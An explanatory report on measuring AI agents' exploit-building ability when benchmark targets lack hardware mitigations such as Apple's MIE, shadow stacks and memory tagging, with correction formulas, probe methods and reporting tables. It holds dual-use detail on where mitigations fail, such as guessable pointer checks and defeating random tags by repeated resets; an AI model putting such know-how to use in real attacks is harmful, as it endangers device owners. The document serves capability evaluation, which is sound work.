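Even an exact count of devices with these mitigations switched on wouldn't show how well protected the likely targets are. Apple says its Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is meant to stop spyware that targets very few people. Those people have the most reason to buy a new iPhone or turn on Android's Advanced Protection, so they may be much better protected than the average owner. A criminal who attacks phones at random is more likely to hit an older or less protected phone.

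### Three classes of device

| Class | Phones | PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully enforced in the main system software | iPhone 17 and later, iPhone Air; Pixel 8 to 10a with GrapheneOS (memory tagging) | Macs with M5 or later |
| Supported but off or partial | iPhone XS to iPhone 16 (no MIE); Pixel 8 to 11 with Google's Android; some other recent Android phones | Macs with M1 to M4 (no MIE); Fedora PCs with a suitable chip and default settings |
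| Unsupported | iPhone X and earlier; Pixel 7 and earlier | Macs with Intel chips; other PCs with chips older than Intel's 11th generation or AMD's Zen 3 |

Windows PCs with suitable chips could be in either of the first two classes, depending on their settings.

A device can also fall into different classes for different mitigations. An M2 Mac fully enforces pointer authentication in its system software but has no memory tagging. No Intel or AMD PC had memory tagging as of July 2026, so leaving it out of an x86 container doesn't make the agent's task easier than it would be on a real PC. The container may still lack a shadow stack that the PC has.

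An emulated target without hardware mitigations can fairly represent a device that also lacks them, such as a Pixel 7 or a PC from 2018, if the software defenses match. It can also represent a Fedora PC whose shadow stack is inactive. But it is a poor substitute for an iPhone 16, which checks signed pointers throughout its system software, and a worse one for an iPhone 17, which also checks memory tags.

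## How can a result from an emulated target be corrected or checked?

The best correction is to run the agent again with the missing mitigation on and count how many of the affected exploits it can still build. Because of a missing mitigation, a success on an emulated target overstates the agent's ability against a given phone or PC only if four things are true:

1. The target lacked the mitigation.
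2. The exploit relied on something that the mitigation blocks.
3. The agent would not have found another way in with the same time and number of attempts.
4. The device enforces the mitigation in the software under attack.

If any of these is false, the missing mitigation made no difference to that success. It is usually easy to show that a target lacked a mitigation, but much harder to show that the agent had no other way in. Few published results include the rerun needed to check this.

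### Probing the target

The most direct way to check a mitigation is to run a small program that does what the mitigation should stop. MSTest, by Ouyang and colleagues, is a suite of such programs. One overwrites its own return address and then returns. If execution continues at the new address, nothing protects returns on that machine. If the processor instead raises an exception that a known mitigation produces, the suite records that mitigation.

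A probe can also fail for no clear reason, and Ouyang and colleagues investigate such failures instead of crediting them to a defense. RIPE, an older suite, generates 850 attacks from a single template, and later researchers found that many of them failed on undefended machines because the generated code was malformed. A tester who counted those failures as blocked attacks would think an unprotected target was protected. Running the same probe on a machine known to lack the mitigation guards against this mistake. Ouyang and colleagues ran their CET tests on an 8th-generation Intel chip, which doesn't support CET, and the CET setting had no effect.

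A tester could easily miss some of the gaps they found. Probes compiled with memory tagging ran without any protection from tags on Amazon's Graviton 3 and Graviton 4 server chips and on Apple's M2 and M3. Only the Tensor G3, the Pixel 8's chip, enforced the tags, and it protected the heap and stack but not global variables.

Pointer authentication worked on Graviton 3, but a failed check didn't stop the program immediately, which gives an attacker a chance to guess. Graviton 4, the M2 and the Tensor G3 don't have this weakness. A laboratory that rents a Graviton 3 server can therefore truthfully report that pointer authentication is on, even though its target is easier to exploit than a phone.

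The attacked program may lack a protection that the probe had, so the tester also has to check the program's own process. MSTest doesn't cover kernels or timing leaks. For a kernel target, the tester would need a probe that makes one bad access inside the kernel.

### Finding out what an exploit relied on

The tester can run the agent's finished exploit again with the mitigation on. A failure suggests that the exploit relied on something the mitigation blocks, but the exploit may also fail because rebuilding the target moved code that it expected at a certain address. To distinguish these causes, the tester also needs to run the exploit on the same rebuilt target with the mitigation off. Intel tested the FreeBSD exploit this way.

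If the agent attacked an x86 target, the tester can rerun the finished exploit with a shadow stack enabled to see whether it still works. The tester can't check pointer authentication or Arm's memory tagging this way, because an x86 exploit won't run on an Arm processor. The tester then has to judge from the exploit itself whether the mitigation would have stopped it, or start again with two Arm targets that differ only in the mitigation.

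Reading hundreds of exploits takes experts a long time, but AI judges could do some of the reading. Wang and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether each exploit relied on the assigned bug. On 58 exploits that human experts had labeled, a GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts' labels on all 58 and a Claude Opus 4.6 judge on 56. A similar judge could sort exploits by whether they change a return address, a function pointer or only data. Because this is a different question, the tester would need new expert labels to check the judge against.

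Whether memory tagging would stop an exploit usually depends more on the bug than on the exploit technique. Nearly every exploit for an overflow into the next block or a use of freed memory starts with an access that tagging could stop. The tester can confirm this on a target that logs failed tag checks without stopping the program. The exploit then runs to the end, and the log lists each access that strict checking would have blocked. A bad access can match a random tag by chance and not be logged, so the tester should repeat the run several times.

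### Letting the agent try again

A finished exploit can't adapt to a mitigation, but an agent can. The tester therefore has to give the agent a new attempt at each affected bug with the mitigation on. Wang and colleagues did this for software defenses, and the same design would work for hardware ones. A fair rerun needs some care:

- **The same effort.** An emulator can slow the target down, so a time limit may lower the score even if the mitigation does nothing. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. *ExploitBench* limits the number of turns instead, which avoids most of this problem.
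- **A repeat with nothing changed.** Agents don't always succeed twice at the same task. The tester should also rerun the affected bugs with the mitigation still off, to see how many successes disappear by chance.
- **A separate count of refusals.** GPT-5.4 declined 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds. A refusal during the rerun would look like a success for the mitigation if the tester counted only solved tasks.

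A failed rerun can also show where the mitigation stopped the agent, if the test grades partial progress as ExploitBench does. If the agent can still write anywhere in memory but can no longer redirect the program, the mitigation has blocked one late step, and a better technique for that step might restore the exploit. If the agent can't build any exploit primitive, the mitigation has stopped it much earlier.

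The tester must also decide whether a different bug counts as another way to exploit the target. On ExploitGym, agents often captured the flag through a bug other than the assigned one. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned bug. Less often, it decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable and searched the program for new ones, sometimes by automated testing.

If a test measures whether an agent can exploit a particular bug, successes through other bugs shouldn't count. They should count if the test measures whether the agent can take over the device, because an attacker can use any bug that works. A rerun that allows only the assigned bug will therefore overstate how much a mitigation protects the device.

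### Counting resets and checking the device

An agent with unlimited resets can get past a random tag by retrying, so the tester should report every reset and crash before each success. Running the finished exploit on, say, 50 fresh starts also helps. About three successes would roughly match lucky guesses against one random tag, while 45 would mean the exploit probably bypasses the tags.

The tester can run the same probes on the device to find out whether it enforces the mitigation. The probes should run in the same kind of process as the one under attack, since a phone may check memory tags in its system software but not in an installed app. A tester can't inspect system processes on an ordinary iPhone, and so has to rely on Apple's documentation or use a special research phone.

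### The correction and an illustrative example

As an invented example, suppose an agent exploits 100 bugs on a target without a shadow stack. Sixty of the exploits work only because the shadow stack is missing, so the share that depends on its absence, d, is 0.6. When the agent tries those 60 bugs again with the shadow stack on, it solves 18, so the share it re-solves, a, is 0.3.

The 40 exploits that never depended on the missing shadow stack still work, and the agent has found new exploits for another 18 bugs. The result that carries over is 58 out of 100. In general, the share that carries over is

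1 − d(1 − a).

The table shows how the answer changes with d and a.

| Share of exploits that depend on the missing mitigation | Agent re-solves none | Agent re-solves 30% | Agent re-solves 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 79% | 88% |
| 60% | 40% | 58% | 76% |
| 90% | 10% | 37% | 64% |

A tester who classifies the exploits but never reruns the agent knows only d. In the example, the true figure could then be anywhere from 40%, which critics get by assuming that every dependent exploit would fail for good, to 100%, which comes from ignoring the mitigation.

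The example also needs an adjustment for chance. If the agent re-solves only 40 of the 60 dependent bugs when it tries again with the mitigation still off, the mitigation accounts for the drop from 40 to 18, not from 60 to 18. The value of a is then 18/40, or 0.45, and the share that carries over rises from 58% to 67%. This assumes that the mitigation reduces the agent's chances of solving each bug by about the same proportion.

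Small samples add more uncertainty. Even without that adjustment, 18 successes in 60 reruns are compatible with a true value of a from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which gives a carry-over between 52% and 64%. With only six dependent exploits, the range would be too wide to be very useful.

Not every device enforces the mitigation. If a share p of devices does, the average over all devices is

1 − pd(1 − a).

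With p at 0.5 and the original values of d and a, the carry-over averages 79%, but it is 58% on a device with the mitigation and 100% on one without it. The average is useful for estimating the harm from an attacker who picks devices at random. Someone who wants to know how safe a particular phone is should use the figure for that phone.

If the device has several mitigations that the target lacked, the tester should turn them all on together and calculate d and a once, because the mitigations' separate effects can't simply be multiplied.

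### What the formula leaves out

The formula starts from successes on the emulated target, so it misses exploits that work only on real hardware. The clearest case is timing leaks, such as the one behind the PACMAN attack on Apple's M1. An agent that can use such a leak might re-solve more bugs on a real chip than in an emulator, so the value of a from an emulated rerun would be too low. Busy memory on a real device might also help an agent, as Suiche's agent claimed after its failed attempt on a virtual Mac.

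The formula also can't account for bugs that aren't in the test. ExploitGym has no iOS bugs, but iPhone attackers can search plenty of iOS code for them. In October 2026, Calif showed a jailbreak (an exploit chain that removes Apple's software restrictions) on an iPhone 18 Pro with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). The jailbreak survived a restart. A week later, Calif jailbroke the new iPhone Duo on its launch day through Signal and iMessage.

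iTnews doesn't credit AI with either jailbreak, and Calif hasn't published the technical details. They are therefore evidence about the phones, not about what AI can do. But they show that the latest iPhones had bugs that experts could exploit despite MIE, and no correction to an ExploitGym score could predict whether an agent would find similar ones.

A test can also err in the other direction if some of its bugs are in programs that phones don't include. An agent's success on those bugs provides no evidence about phones, even after the correction.

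### Where to run the corrected test

The price of a phone is rarely the main obstacle. The iPhone 17e, which has an A19 chip, starts at $599, according to MacRumors' *Apple Again Tests Background Security Updates in iOS 26.3 and macOS Tahoe* (2026). Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, so repeating its 18 full exploits three times each would cost about $11,000, roughly the price of 18 of these phones.

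Access is the harder problem because an agent can't run its own tools on an ordinary iPhone or look inside the system after a crash. The phone must also still have the bug, and ten days after the demonstration of Calif's jailbreak, Apple's iOS 27.2 update fixed most of the flaws behind it. PCs are much easier to test on because a tester can install an old system, attach a debugger and restart the machine remotely.

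Apple lends researchers a Security Research Device, which solves part of the access problem. Apple describes it as a "specially fused iPhone" for work on iOS without having to bypass its security features. Researchers get shell access and can run any tools. They can also change the kernel, so a tester should score the final exploit on Apple's standard kernel to avoid weakening the target by accident. The tester would also have to confirm that the phone has an A19 or later chip.

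Apple's conditions limit how many laboratories can use its phone loan program. Under the 2025 terms, Apple lends a limited number of phones for renewable 12-month periods to people with a record of finding security flaws. The phone must stay on the borrower's premises, and only people Apple has authorized may use it. A laboratory would need to ask Apple whether an AI agent may operate the phone on an authorized user's behalf. The program also excludes third-party apps, so it wouldn't cover an attack on a messaging app such as Signal.

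Borrowers must promptly report any vulnerability they find or test with the phone. When the program began, Tsai (2020) objected in *Apple Security Research Device Program* that researchers couldn't discuss a bug until Apple fixed it, and that Apple had no deadline to fix it. Ben Hawkes of Google's Project Zero said his team probably couldn't take part because it publishes bugs after 90 days. These rules matter less for a test that uses old, fixed bugs, but agents sometimes switch to new ones, which the laboratory would then have to report to Apple.

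Virtual machines that pass the host's processor features through to the target are the best choice for shadow stacks, because suitable x86 servers are easy to rent. They are a poor choice for memory tagging, because Ouyang and colleagues found no protection from it on Graviton 3 or Graviton 4. A laboratory that needs hundreds of targets with memory tagging will probably have to simulate the tags in software. Researchers already simulate hardware they can't get. For example, Ouyang and colleagues tested Arm's experimental Morello processor on a simulator because the real board wasn't available outside the UK.

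| Option | Cost | Scale | Main error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical PCs | Hundreds of dollars or more each, plus upkeep | Dozens of machines | Results may not apply to other chips and settings |
| Physical phones | From $599 for an iPhone with MIE, plus a lot of staff time | A few to dozens | Few suitable old versions; agent sees little after a crash |
| Apple's Security Research Device | A loan, with strict conditions | Very few | Differences from a standard iPhone; possible changes to the kernel |
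| Virtual machine with the host's features | Server rental | Hundreds | Missing features on many Arm servers; unlimited resets |
| Software simulation of one mitigation | Server rental, with slower runs | Hundreds | No timing leaks; the rest of the device is absent |

A sensible compromise is to rerun all the dependent exploits on cheaper simulated or virtualized targets and repeat a random sample on physical devices. The sample should include bugs that the agent failed to re-solve, because a timing leak or busier memory might let it succeed on the device. If the two sets of results agree, the simulated or virtualized targets are probably good enough for the rest.

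Scoring a test on a phone requires reliable proof of success. Since November 2025, Apple's bug bounty has used Target Flags, which Apple describes as a way for researchers to "objectively demonstrate vulnerabilities". They resemble the secret strings in ExploitGym. A laboratory could use similar flags so that an agent can't pass just by claiming that it gained control.

### Reporting the target

There seems to be no published standard for reporting which hardware mitigations were active in an AI exploitation test, though some existing work comes close. Ouyang and colleagues list each platform's processor, operating system, compiler version and compiler settings, and note when they had to change a C library setting to get a shadow stack. ExploitBench fixes the version of every software component so that others can rebuild the same target, and reports the number of attempts, the turn limit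 and the cost.

Calif's challenge is a useful precedent for tests on physical devices. Calif published the two bugs after Apple fixed them in macOS 26.6, and specified the required defenses and what counts as success. Anyone with a suitable Mac on an earlier version can therefore attempt the same task. But Calif asks entrants only to document their process, so two entries could differ in how many crashes and restarts they needed.

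The table combines these practices into a short report for the invented example, with a virtual machine as the target.

| What to report | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Processor and type of target | Intel Sapphire Rapids; virtual machine on KVM |
| Software versions | Linux 6.18 on the host, QEMU 11.0.0, and the exact kernel, C library and compiler settings in the target |
| State of the mitigation | First test: no shadow stack. Rerun: shadow stack active in the attacked process, and a probe triggers the expected fault |
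| Agent's effort | Up to 300 turns and one attempt per bug |
| Help available to the agent | Debugger during development, none during scoring |
| Resets | Median of 12 before a success |
| Reliability | Finished exploits work on a median of 46 out of 50 fresh starts |
| Results | 100 bugs solved, of which 60 depend on the missing shadow stack; of those, 40 re-solved with it off and 18 with it on |
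| Other failures in the rerun | 2 refusals |

The entry for the mitigation's state should come from a measurement inside the target, not from the processor's name or a settings file.
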